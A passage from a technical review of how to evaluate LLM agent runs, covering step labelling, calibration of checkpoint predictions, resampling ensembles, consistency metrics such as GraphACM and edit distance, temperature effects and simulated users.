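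*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, so it doesn't rely on opinion. This takes more computation, and it still needs a rule for mistakes the agent could have corrected. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tells its AI judge to prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible. By that rule, the shop agent's decisive step could be as late as step 12, when it submitted the fix.

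### Two ways to label a step

The disagreement over steps 3 and 12 comes from two meanings of a "good" step. Under the local-goal convention, a step is good if it did what it was supposed to do. Under the survival convention, which Lin and colleagues present alongside it, a step is good if the run could still succeed afterwards. Step 3 failed to find the fault, which was its local goal, but the run could still have succeeded because a trial order at step 11 would have exposed the mistake.

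Local-goal labels require someone to judge each step. Much of the experience with this comes from process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in the later phase they stopped at the first negative one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses only the first error, because it may be unclear what "correct" means after that. The shop agent's steps 4 to 9 are hard to label for this reason, since they were careful repairs to code that wasn't the cause.

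Human labels are expensive, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out, so researchers often estimate survival automatically by restarting the model several times after each step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight restarts per step. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

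For the twelve-step shop run, eight restarts per step would mean 96 restarts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search. The search restarts from the middle of the solution, then continues in the second half if any restart succeeds and in the first half if none does. That would take about four rounds, or 32 restarts, for the shop run.

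Hard labels are unreliable when success is unlikely but possible. If each restart has a 10% chance of success, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and the label will wrongly mark the run as lost. The labels also depend on the model that continues the run. *SCAN* (2025) shows this for mathematical solutions, where the labels measure what the completing model can still achieve. The shop agent's step 3 might get different labels depending on whether the model continuing the run is strong enough to recover from it. If the model repairs a mistake later, the hard label counts the mistake as a correct step, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) illustrates.

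### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying together an agent's confidence reports from every step can give the wrong probability that the run succeeds, even if the reports are perfectly calibrated under the local-goal convention. Their proof uses a two-step example with a fair coin.

Suppose a single coin flip decides a two-step run, and both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the reports is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Reports of 0.5 are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. Since the reports are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only the reports could give the run's correct chance of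 success in both.

The missing information is the correlation $r$ between the two steps. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This formula rearranges the definition of a correlation. The covariance of two outcomes scored as 0 or 1 is the chance that both succeed minus $p_1p_2$, and each square root is a standard deviation. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 0.9, each square root is 0.3, so the chance that both steps succeed is $0.81 + 0.09r$.

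| Correlation $r$ | Chance that both steps succeed | Chance that step 2 succeeds if step 1 did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the correct calculation, which multiplies each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product is exactly the chance that every step succeeds, here 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. For longer runs, correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to calculate this chance, because they don't determine how three or more steps behave together.

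When successes at different steps are positively correlated, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that a run gets through all of them. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a built-in planner can count how many actions remain. They labelled a step as correct if it didn't increase that count. For one model, the product of the success rates of the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs got all 20 steps right. Over 50 steps, the product was 14%, and 27% of runs got every step right.

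A product that is too high therefore needs another explanation, most obviously that the model overstates its confidence. In another of their experiments, a model answered four school math problems in a row. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, the product of its actual success rates was 0.37, and it got all four right 42% of the time. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring the correlation lowered it by only 0.05.

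Survival labels fix only part of the problem, though Lin and colleagues suggest that they remove it. They do remove the example in which the run never succeeds, because success is already impossible after step 1 and a report of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. But when both steps depend on the same side of the coin, the labels are the same under either convention, and the product is still 0.25 instead of 0.5. The main advantage of survival labels is that they make multiplication unnecessary. If success is still possible after the last step, the run has succeeded, so the last label is the outcome. However, nobody can observe these labels during a run, and estimating them is the same problem as predicting the outcome.

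### When agents recover

The two-step formula, like the compounding sum, gives the run's chance of success only if the agent never repairs a failed step. In the middle row of the table, if half of the runs with a failed step still succeeded, the success rate would be 0.93 instead of 0.855.

Some agents change course often. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts, and looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried the clues separately for three steps, combined them at step 4, and opened the right person's page at step 5. The first three searches arguably failed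 under local-goal labels, but they didn't harm the run.

Agents can also recover too late to finish the task. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that agents regained the progress lost to their first error in about 60% of the runs that contained one, but only 10% of those runs succeeded for one model and 8% for another. They attribute this to the steps agents spent undoing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Harder tasks may also cause both more errors and more failures, so the first error didn't necessarily cause the run to fail.

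If agents can recover, it is safer to compare predictions directly with the final outcome, which requires no step labels at all.

### Predictions at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues require predictions made at checkpoints to be calibrated separately at each step number. For example, among the runs that reach step 10 and are given a 0.7 chance of success there, 70% should succeed, and the same should hold at step 20.

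Stored runs are enough to test this. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes prefixes of increasing length from each run and labels every prefix with the run's final outcome. *Divergent Paths* (2026) cuts its training runs at random points and notes that the decisive moment comes at different stages in different tasks.

The choice of checkpoints shouldn't depend on the signal under test. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examines a predictor that stops a coding run as soon as its confidence in success or failure reaches 0.95. Cao takes the average confidence at the stopping points and subtracts the share of those predictions that were right. The difference is a good test of the stopping rule, but it gives little information about the signal at other points in the run.

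To summarise calibration over all checkpoints, Lin and colleagues define the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. The analyst collects the predictions from every checkpoint of every run and sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The score is

$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m-\bar{q}_m\right|,$$

where $n$ is the total number of predictions and $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$. Within that bin, $\bar{q}_m$ is the average prediction and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share that came from successful runs. A score of 0 is best. The result depends somewhat on the number and width of the bins.

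*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similarly named measure, Trajectory-ECE, which first reduces each run to one number, such as its last, average or lowest confidence. It can measure the quality of a finished run's confidence but not show the step where that confidence went wrong.

### How pooling hides late overconfidence

TC-ECE can also miss calibration errors, because it mixes early and late predictions in the same bins. Suppose 100 runs reach step 5 and 40 of them are still going at step 30. The agent gives every run a 60% chance of success at both checkpoints.

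| Checkpoint | Runs | Average prediction | Success rate | Prediction minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Step 30 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Both together | 140 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The TC-ECE is 0, a perfect score, even though the agent is slightly underconfident at step 5 and badly overconfident at step 30, when a warning would be most useful. The errors cancel because all 140 predictions fall in the same bin.

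The agent's confidence stayed the same in this example, but the group of runs changed. Of the 60 runs that finished before step 30, 52 succeeded, so the remaining runs had a much lower success rate. On many tasks, successful runs finish early while failing ones continue until they hit the limit. A run still going at step 30 is then more likely to fail than it was at the start, and an agent that doesn't account for this will become overconfident even if nothing else goes wrong.

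Lin and colleagues saw the same thing when an agent looked up answers to 300 questions with a limit of six steps. Only 55 of the 300 runs reached step 4, and only 15 reached step 6. The success rate fell from 66% for all runs to 13% for those 15, while the agent's stated chance of success went from too low to too high.

They recommend reporting calibration separately for each step number or band of steps, along with the number of runs in each group. The report should include the signed gap, as in the last column of the table, because absolute gaps don't show whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident. Large gaps in small groups need careful interpretation, since chance alone can produce them. In a simulation based on the 300-question experiment, a perfectly calibrated predictor's calibration error at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its pooled TC-ECE.

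Pooling also gives long runs more influence, because a run with 30 checkpoints counts ten times as much as one with three. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version that gives every run the same total weight.

### Step number or fraction of the run

Step 10 may be near the end of a short run but near the start of a long one, so an analyst can compare runs by normalised progress, which is the step number divided by the total number of steps. Li and colleagues used eleven evenly spaced points from 0% to 100% and kept only runs with at least 11 steps, so that each run covered all the points. Normalising shows how far into a run a signal becomes useful. But the 11-step minimum excludes short runs, which may be a large share on some tasks. On one of their three benchmarks, the average run had only 13.5 steps.

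A run's total length is unknown until the run ends, so a monitor can't act on a rule such as "stop at the halfway point if confidence is low". The total length may also reveal the outcome, if failing runs tend to be longer.

The choice can reverse a finding. At step 1 of the 300-question experiment, the agent was underconfident by 17 percentage points, but in the first quarter of normalised progress it was overconfident. The two measurements cover different runs. A three-step run is a third of the way through after its first step, so it has no checkpoint in the first quarter. Only the 55 runs with four or more steps have one, and just 35% of those runs succeeded.

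Lin and colleagues recommend using the step number or the fraction of a known step limit for a monitor that must work during a run. With a limit of 50, step 10 is always 20% of the budget, whether the run ends at step 12 or step 50. If every task has the same limit, the two measures are equivalent. The fraction becomes useful when limits differ, because an agent at step 10 has only 10 steps left to recover under a limit of 20, but 70 under a limit of 80.

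## Resampling runs and measuring how far they disagree

To measure self-consistency or resampling divergence, an analyst has to decide what varies between runs and how to turn the transcripts into a number. Both choices affect what the number means.

### Four ways to build an ensemble

The simplest ensemble repeats the whole task from the same starting point. The runs differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and each choice changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. This is more like the random noise that some forecasting centres add to a model's calculations as it runs than like forecasters' perturbed starting conditions. Repetition shows how much the result depends on chance during the run, but not whether the agent would have acted differently if the customer had worded the complaint another way. It also can't reveal a mistake that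 the model makes every time.

Restarting from a checkpoint keeps the run up to that point and repeats the rest. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. On one task, 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 succeeded, but none of the 32 from just after it did. At step 6 the agent had run a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Restarts show what is still undecided at a given step, but they inherit every earlier mistake, so they can all agree because they all fail, as they did after step 6. Weather forecasters also start new ensembles from the latest conditions, but they change those conditions slightly for each run. Restarted agents all get an exact copy of the same history, so all the variation comes from what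 happens next.

Rewording the task is the closest equivalent to perturbing a forecast's starting conditions. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to write five paraphrases of each task, and found that some agents were much more sensitive to the wording than others. Forecasters can match their perturbations to the known errors of their instruments, but there is no such standard for how much to vary the wording of a request. The spread in results therefore depends partly on how freely the paraphraser writes. It also includes the ordinary variation between runs, which an analyst can separate out only by running each wording several times. Rewording won't reveal a problem that every version shares, such as a complaint that leaves out an essential detail.

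Using different models corresponds to the forecasters' perturbed-model ensembles. A second model may catch a mistake that the first always makes, unless it makes the same mistake. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compares repeated runs to a deep ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained separately from different random seeds. But repeated runs of one agent all use the same weights, while the networks in a deep ensemble have different ones. Training several large language models that differ only in their seeds would produce a true deep ensemble, but few organisations could afford it. Mixing existing models is much cheaper, but they may differ in skill. If two weak models disagree with a strong one, the spread is large even when the strong one is right.

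### Four runs of one task

A customer has ordered a medium jacket and a medium shirt, and asks to change the jacket to a large. Here are four invented runs of an agent handling the request.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up order | check stock | update item (jacket) | send message | large jacket |
| 2 | look up order | check stock | update item (shirt) | send message | large shirt |
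| 3 | check stock | look up order | update item (jacket) | send message | large jacket |
| 4 | look up order | remove item (jacket) | add item (jacket) | send message | large jacket |

Runs 1, 3 and 4 succeed. Run 2 changes the wrong item.

The most direct measure is the share of runs that give the commonest result. Mehta writes it as

$$s=\max_a\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f_i=a],$$

where $k$ is the number of runs, $f_i$ is the result of run $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[f_i=a]$ is 1 if that result is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Here $s$ is ¾.

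Semantic entropy also takes the less common results into account. The analyst groups results that mean the same thing, finds the share $p_c$ of runs in each group, and computes

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c.$$

The entropy is 0 if all runs agree. For the four runs it is $-0.75\log_2 0.75-0.25\log_2 0.25\approx 0.81$ bits, and four different results would give 2 bits. Entropy can differ even when $s$ is the same. For example, $s$ is ½ whether four runs split 2–2 or 2–1–1, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 1.5 bits in the second. This version of entropy needs only the finished runs, while others also use the model's token probabilities.

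When a question has a short answer, we can compare the answers from different runs. An agent that changes an order also writes a closing message, but Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that such a message is often only the agent's own report of what it did. Runs 1 and 2 might both end with "I've changed the size for you" even if they left the order in different states, so the final state of the order is safer evidence.

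### Comparing the actions

Bouchard and Chauhan adapt four measures to compare the actions in two runs. All four use only each action's type, such as "update item", and ignore its arguments, such as which item to update.

First-action match is the share of the other runs that start with the same type of action as a chosen reference run. If run 1 is the reference, runs 2 and 4 match it and run 3 doesn't, so the score is ⅔. The score varies little if nearly all runs start with the same type of action. On τ²-bench, the first action is usually a message to the user.

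The Jaccard similarity compares the sets of action types, $A$ and $B$, that occur in two runs:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Runs 1 and 4 both look up the order and send a message. Between them they use six types of action, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure ignores the sequence of actions and any repetition, so checking the stock ten times counts the same as checking it once.

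The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each type occurs. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the shares of type $a$ among the actions in the two runs, and let $m_a$ be the average of $p_a$ and $q_a$. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\frac12\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no type in common. In runs 1 and 4, every type that occurs has a share of ¼. The two shared types contribute nothing, because their $p_a$, $q_a$ and $m_a$ are all equal. "Check stock" and "update item" occur only in run 1, so their $m_a$ is ⅛ and each adds ¼ × log₂ 2 = ¼ to the first sum. "Remove item" and "add item" occur only in run 4, and each adds ¼ to the second sum. Each sum is therefore ½, and so is the divergence.

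Some papers report its square root instead, as *COGENT* (2026) does when comparing agents' actions with people's, so values from different papers may not be on the same scale. For runs 1 and 4, the square root is 0.71.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Turning run 1 into run 4 takes two substitutions in four steps, so the distance is 0.5. Turning run 1 into run 3 also takes two edits, because their first two actions are swapped.

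The four runs form six pairs:

| Pair | Same result? | Jaccard similarity | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | yes | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | no | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | yes | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Runs 1 and 2 are identical on all three action measures, but one succeeds and the other fails. Runs 3 and 4 are the furthest apart by edit distance, yet they reach the same result. An analyst who used the actions to decide which run to distrust would pick run 4.

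Including the arguments helps only slightly. "Update jacket" and "update shirt" then count as different actions, and the edit distance between runs 1 and 2 rises to 0.25. This is still the smallest of the six distances, because edit distance weights every difference equally, whether or not it affects the customer.

The measures also have different scales. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs and subtract the average distance from 1. On this scale, the four runs score 0.75 for consistency of action frequencies and 0.54 for consistency of action sequences. Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern across their own agents, with frequencies much more consistent than sequences, and concluded that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. Only the size of that gap is informative, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs can never exceed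 their edit distance as defined here, so frequencies always score at least as high as sequences.

### Asking a model to judge the results

Bouchard and Chauhan's last measure compares the outcomes of runs rather than their actions. A separate language model, used as a judge, reads two complete transcripts and labels whether both runs had the same outcome for the customer. The *trajectory equivalence rate* is the share of sampled runs that the judge labels equivalent to the reference run. With run 1 as the reference, an accurate judge would accept runs 3 and 4 and reject run 2, for a score of ⅔.

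The judge isn't told whether either run succeeded and is instructed not to guess. It must compare the runs' net effects, ignoring changes the agent later reverses, extra questions, and differences in the order of steps. To count as equivalent, the runs must match on every part of the request. If both leave the request unresolved, the judge may call them equivalent only if they end in the same way, for example by refusing for the same reason.

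Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge on 1,365 pairs of shopping and airline runs for which the final state of the database showed whether the two runs were equivalent. Of the pairs the judge called equivalent, 88% were, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs. A larger judge model gave the same verdict on 91% of the airline pairs. But the check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database comparison couldn't show whether they had failed in the same way. The judge is therefore least tested on repeated mistakes, where agreement between runs is most misleading.

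### The point of first divergence

These measures summarise two runs with one number, but a developer may also want to know where the runs began to differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, number the tokens in each transcript, including the output of tools, and define the point of first divergence as

$$\tau_{\text{div}}=\min\{n : t_n\neq t'_n\},$$

where $t_n$ and $t'_n$ are the tokens at position $n$ in the two transcripts.

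Across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. In one example, an agent worked on the same problem in Django, a web framework, in two separate runs. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

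One pair of runs isn't enough to conclude that the phrasing decided the outcome, because nearly all pairs diverge early, including those that end in the same way. A proper test would be to restart the agent many times from just after each phrase and compare the success rates.

Comparing actions instead of tokens filters out differences in phrasing. Mehta records the first step at which repeated runs take different actions. In tests on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 70B's runs had diverged by step 2 on about half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend on the number of runs, because ten runs have more chances to diverge by step 2 than three do.

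Early divergence isn't necessarily worse than late divergence. In the jacket example, runs 1 and 3 diverge at step 1 but reach the same result. Runs 1 and 2 don't diverge until step 3, and only if the analyst counts a difference in arguments as divergence, but that difference changes the outcome.

### GraphACM

Once two runs have diverged, step 5 in one may present the agent with a different situation from step 5 in the other. If the agent then takes different actions, it may be responding sensibly to different circumstances. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, therefore compare actions taken in the same situation, whatever the step number. The method has five stages:

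1. Run the task several times. Ma and colleagues use ten runs.
2. Describe the agent's situation before each action. This description, called an abstract state, combines the state of the environment with relevant information from the agent's history. In a simulated online shop, for example, it includes the current page, the selected options and the pages already opened.
3. Merge identical states from different runs into one node of a graph, and draw each action as an arrow to the next state.
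4. For each node $v$, compute the consistency $S_v$, which is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there, with the same arguments. If only one run reaches the node, set $S_v$ to 0.
5. Combine the nodes into a score for the task,

$$S_G=\frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\text{total number of actions in all runs}},$$

where $n_v$ is the number of runs that reach node $v$. The uncertainty is $1-S_G$.

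For the jacket task, let a state consist of the contents of the order and the facts the agent has looked up.

| State | Runs | Next actions | $S_v$ | $n_vS_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing looked up | 1, 2, 3, 4 | look up order (3), check stock (1) | 1/2 | 2 |
| order known | 1, 2, 4 | check stock (2), remove jacket (1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| order and stock known | 1, 2, 3 | update jacket (2), update shirt (1) | 1/3 | 1 |
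| jacket updated | 1, 3 | send message (2) | 1 | 2 |
| four other states | one run each | | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6. The four runs contain 16 actions, so $S_G$ is 6/16, or 0.375.

Unlike the other measures, the graph shows where the runs disagree. Runs 1, 2 and 3 all reach a state in which the agent knows the order and the stock, although run 3 takes a different route. In that state, two runs update the jacket and one updates the shirt. A reviewer who looked at that node would find the mistake immediately. But the runs also disagree at other nodes in ways that turned out not to matter, and $S_v$ can't distinguish those disagreements from this one.

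Ma and colleagues give a real example from ALFWorld, in which the agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten successful runs, with 60 actions in all, merge into 11 states. At the start, five runs look around and five go straight to the first countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 agree, so $S_v$ is 0.44. All ten runs later meet at the second countertop and take identical actions from there, so they disagree only during the search for the saltshaker.

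The result depends on how the analyst defines a state. In the jacket task, run 4 ends with the same order as runs 1 and 3, but the graph puts it in a different final state because the agent never checked the stock. If the definition is too detailed, almost no states merge and the score is low for every task. If it is too broad, the graph merges situations that call for different actions. Ma and colleagues wrote a separate definition for each of their three benchmarks.

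Measuring disagreement between runs also requires deciding when two actions are the same. In ALFWorld, "go to" accounts for 41–60% of steps, so ignoring the destination would hide many of the agent's decisions. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the agents called around 200 different functions. Those function names already distinguish many actions, and requiring identical arguments as well may count trivial differences as disagreement.

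Repeated steps also lower the score, so it partly measures wasted steps. If a run returns to a state, GraphACM uses only its last action there, but the denominator still counts every action. Ten runs that all went round the same loop would score lower than ten that took the direct route, even though the looping runs agreed completely.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, and higher values make it more likely to pick others. Even at 0, runs differ because of rounding errors and the way servers process many requests together. Rabanser and colleagues used 0 where they could, to measure only this remaining variation. Bouchard and Chauhan made their reference run at 0 and three others at 0.7. Ma and colleagues used 1.0.

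Temperature can change how much runs disagree without changing their accuracy. When Mehta raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's temperature from 0 to 0.7, the average number of different action sequences in five runs rose from 1.0 to 1.7, while accuracy stayed at 85%. The test covered only 20 questions, but it suggests that the amount of disagreement means little by itself. An analyst can compare disagreement across tasks only if every run used the same settings.

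Choosing a temperature for convenience may also change how well the agent performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one set of tools, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20% at 0. Unless there is a reason to do otherwise, it makes sense to test the agent at the temperature it will use in practice.

The temperature setting's effect is also worth checking, because a setting that isn't fully applied can make a model look almost perfectly self-consistent. Mehta's first runs of Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 produced identical action sequences more than 99% of the time. The service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed top_p, a setting that limits the choice to the most likely tokens. After that, ten runs contained an average of 3.2 different sequences.

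### The number of runs

With three runs, the share that gives the commonest result can only be ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Mehta gives a margin of error for this share that holds with 95% probability:

$$\varepsilon_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2k}}.$$

With three runs, the margin is 0.78, which is too wide to be useful. It falls to 0.43 with ten runs and 0.30 with twenty. These are worst-case bounds, so the typical error is smaller.

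The share is also too high on average in small ensembles, because the analyst picks the most common result after seeing the runs. If an agent gives each of two answers half the time, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise. The average share is then ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75, although the true share is 0.5. The share of agreeing pairs doesn't have this problem. It is 1 when all three runs agree and ⅓ when they split, which averages exactly 0.5. Ma and colleagues prove the general result for $S_v$, assuming runs choose their actions independently. Pairwise agreement is therefore the better choice when some tasks have more runs than others.

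There is no standard number of runs. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday service tasks, uses four per task, a number chosen after resampling from 32 trials. Four runs suit estimating an average score over many tasks, which is easier than measuring disagreement on each one.

### Restoring the environment

Each run has to start from the same state. If run 1 changes the jacket to large and nobody resets the order, the agent in run 2 will find nothing to do. Mehta notes that runs that share a database in this way are no longer exchangeable.

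Restarting halfway through a run is harder because the analyst has to recreate the state the agent had reached. The analyst can restore a saved snapshot or replay the recorded actions from the beginning. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses snapshots for simple games but replays actions in ALFWorld, which has no general way to save snapshots. Replay works only if the same action always has the same effect and the analyst can reset everything outside the environment.

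Shen and colleagues replayed the commands of each coding run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software and files. After every step they compared the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They could recreate only 74% of the runs. The rest printed values that differed in more than these harmless ways from one execution to the next, so the researchers dropped them. Results from restarts may therefore not apply to less predictable environments.

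A snapshot can be incomplete. The ones in *RippleCP* (2026) take about 4 seconds to save and 10 seconds to restore. They contain the agent's files and transcript but not its running programs, so a server the agent had started would be missing after a restart. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that include running programs and browser memory and can start several runs from one state. Even these can't guarantee identical behaviour if the agent relies on outside services.

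The analyst must also decide how many steps to allow after a restart. Shen and colleagues gave each restart only the steps left from the original limit of 100, and 31% of restarts used them all. For ten of the runs, they repeated the experiment with a full 100 steps after each restart. In four of those ten, the step with the largest drop in the chance of success moved by more than three places.

### Simulated users

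In many benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer, and its replies can also differ between runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes this simulated user as "part of the measuring apparatus". Bouchard and Chauhan set their simulated user to temperature 0 to limit the variation, but each run was still a new conversation, so their measures reflect both the agent and the simulated user.

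The choice of simulated user can have a large effect on an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the model that played the user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports similar sensitivity for a GPT-4o agent on the earlier benchmark τ-bench. In *UserProxyBench*, simulated users who strayed from their goal lowered the success rate by about 52 percentage points on average, while those who revealed information too early, a much more common fault, lowered it by 4. Early disclosure could still make runs look inconsistent, because an agent that already has the information can skip some of its questions.

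To separate the two sources of variation, Bouchard and Chauhan used recorded airline conversations. Before each of the agent's 647 actions, they gave the agent the conversation so far and asked five times for its next action, without carrying out any of the answers. On average, 92% of the new actions had the same name as the original. At the least stable point in each run, however, the average was only 49%, so an average over the whole run can hide a very uncertain decision.

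Variation in the user's behavior belongs in an estimate of how often a deployed agent will fail, because real customers also phrase things differently and change their minds. Excluding it helps a developer find where the agent's own choices vary between runs.

### Actions that can't be repeated, and cost

An agent that makes payments, sends emails or deletes files can't safely do the same task five times. An analyst can instead run the ensemble on a copy of the environment. Shen and colleagues' containers had no network access, so nothing the agent did could affect the outside world. Without a copy, an analyst can sample the next action without carrying it out, as in the airline test. That would show whether the agent switches between updating the jacket and updating the shirt, but not whether it would notice and correct a mistake.

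The main cost is the extra runs. Mehta puts the cost of three runs on a Wikipedia question at 3 to 15 cents. Ma and colleagues budgeted about $245 to run GPT-5.4-mini ten times on each of 502 tasks, or roughly 5 cents a run. Comparing the runs afterwards costs much less. Most of the action measures need no further model calls, and Bouchard and Chauhan's judge costs about 0.2 cents per task.

A restart takes fewer steps than a complete run because it skips the early ones, but the number of restarts can grow quickly. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 restarts per failed run, although 55 of those served only to test other methods. For the 12-step shop run, five restarts after each of the first 11 steps would take 330 steps, about as many as 27 complete runs. Five restarts after step 4 and five after step 8 would take 60 steps, as many as five complete runs.

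## Applying the forecasters' test to success and failure

Forecasters compare an ensemble with the weather that follows. Researchers can compare an ensemble of repeated agent runs with either the grade of the next run or the correct answer to the task.

### The next run

Suppose an agent has attempted a task eight times and succeeded six times. The obvious forecast is that a ninth attempt has a 75% chance of success. If the ninth attempt uses the same model, settings and starting state, it is exchangeable with the first eight.

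*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes the model behind this forecast. Each task has a true success rate $\rho$, which may differ between agents. Given $\rho$, the runs are independent, and each succeeds with probability $\rho$. Nobody observes $\rho$ directly, so the six successes in eight runs give only an estimate of it.

However, this forecast needs graded runs. A benchmark can supply them, and so can a company that gives an agent the same job every week and checks the results. But a new task usually has no grader, and people want a warning because they don't know whether the result is right.

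### The correct answer

Without grades, an analyst can still measure how much the runs agree. The share of runs that gave the most common answer becomes the forecast probability that the answer is correct. If four of five runs name the checkout module as the cause, the forecast is an 80% chance that the module is at fault.

An agent's runs can share a mistake, so we can't assume that the correct answer is exchangeable with the runs' answers. Agreement among runs can therefore be a good predictor of the next run's answer but a poor predictor of whether that answer is correct. Relying on agreement requires evidence from graded tasks that accuracy rises with it, for the same agent and similar tasks.

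For tasks with short answers, a quick check is to compare average accuracy with the average share of pairs of runs that agree. The two would be equal if the correct answer were exchangeable with the runs' answers, because a run would then match the correct answer as often as it matched another run. This is the spread-error equality again, with a distance of 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones. If pairs of runs agree 80% of the time but individual runs are right 60% of the time, agreement overstates accuracy. As with weather ensembles, passing this check on average doesn't show that agreement identifies which tasks to distrust.

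### Runs at different temperatures

A run at temperature 0 is not exchangeable with runs at a higher temperature, even with the same model and task. Suppose that at temperature 0.7 an agent updates the jacket in 60% of runs and the shirt in 40%. At temperature 0 it might update the jacket nearly every time. A 60% forecast for the jacket would then be right for another run at 0.7 but much too low for the run at 0.

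Weather ensembles often contain a similar odd member, the control forecast, which starts from the best estimate of current conditions without any perturbation. Spaeth and Roberts left out the control when they tested 11-member ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using only the ten perturbed members.

Bouchard and Chauhan graded the temperature-0 run and measured its agreement with three runs at temperature 0.7. This is a valid way to test whether agreement predicts success, but an analyst can't use the theory of perfect ensembles to predict how steep the relationship should be. To use the theory, an analyst can grade one of the runs at 0.7 instead.

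### The test on an invented agent

A hypothetical agent answers questions that each have two plausible answers. It attempts each question four times at the same settings. Three runs form the ensemble, and the fourth is held out.

| Runs that give the commonest answer | Share of questions | Held-out run gives that answer | That answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

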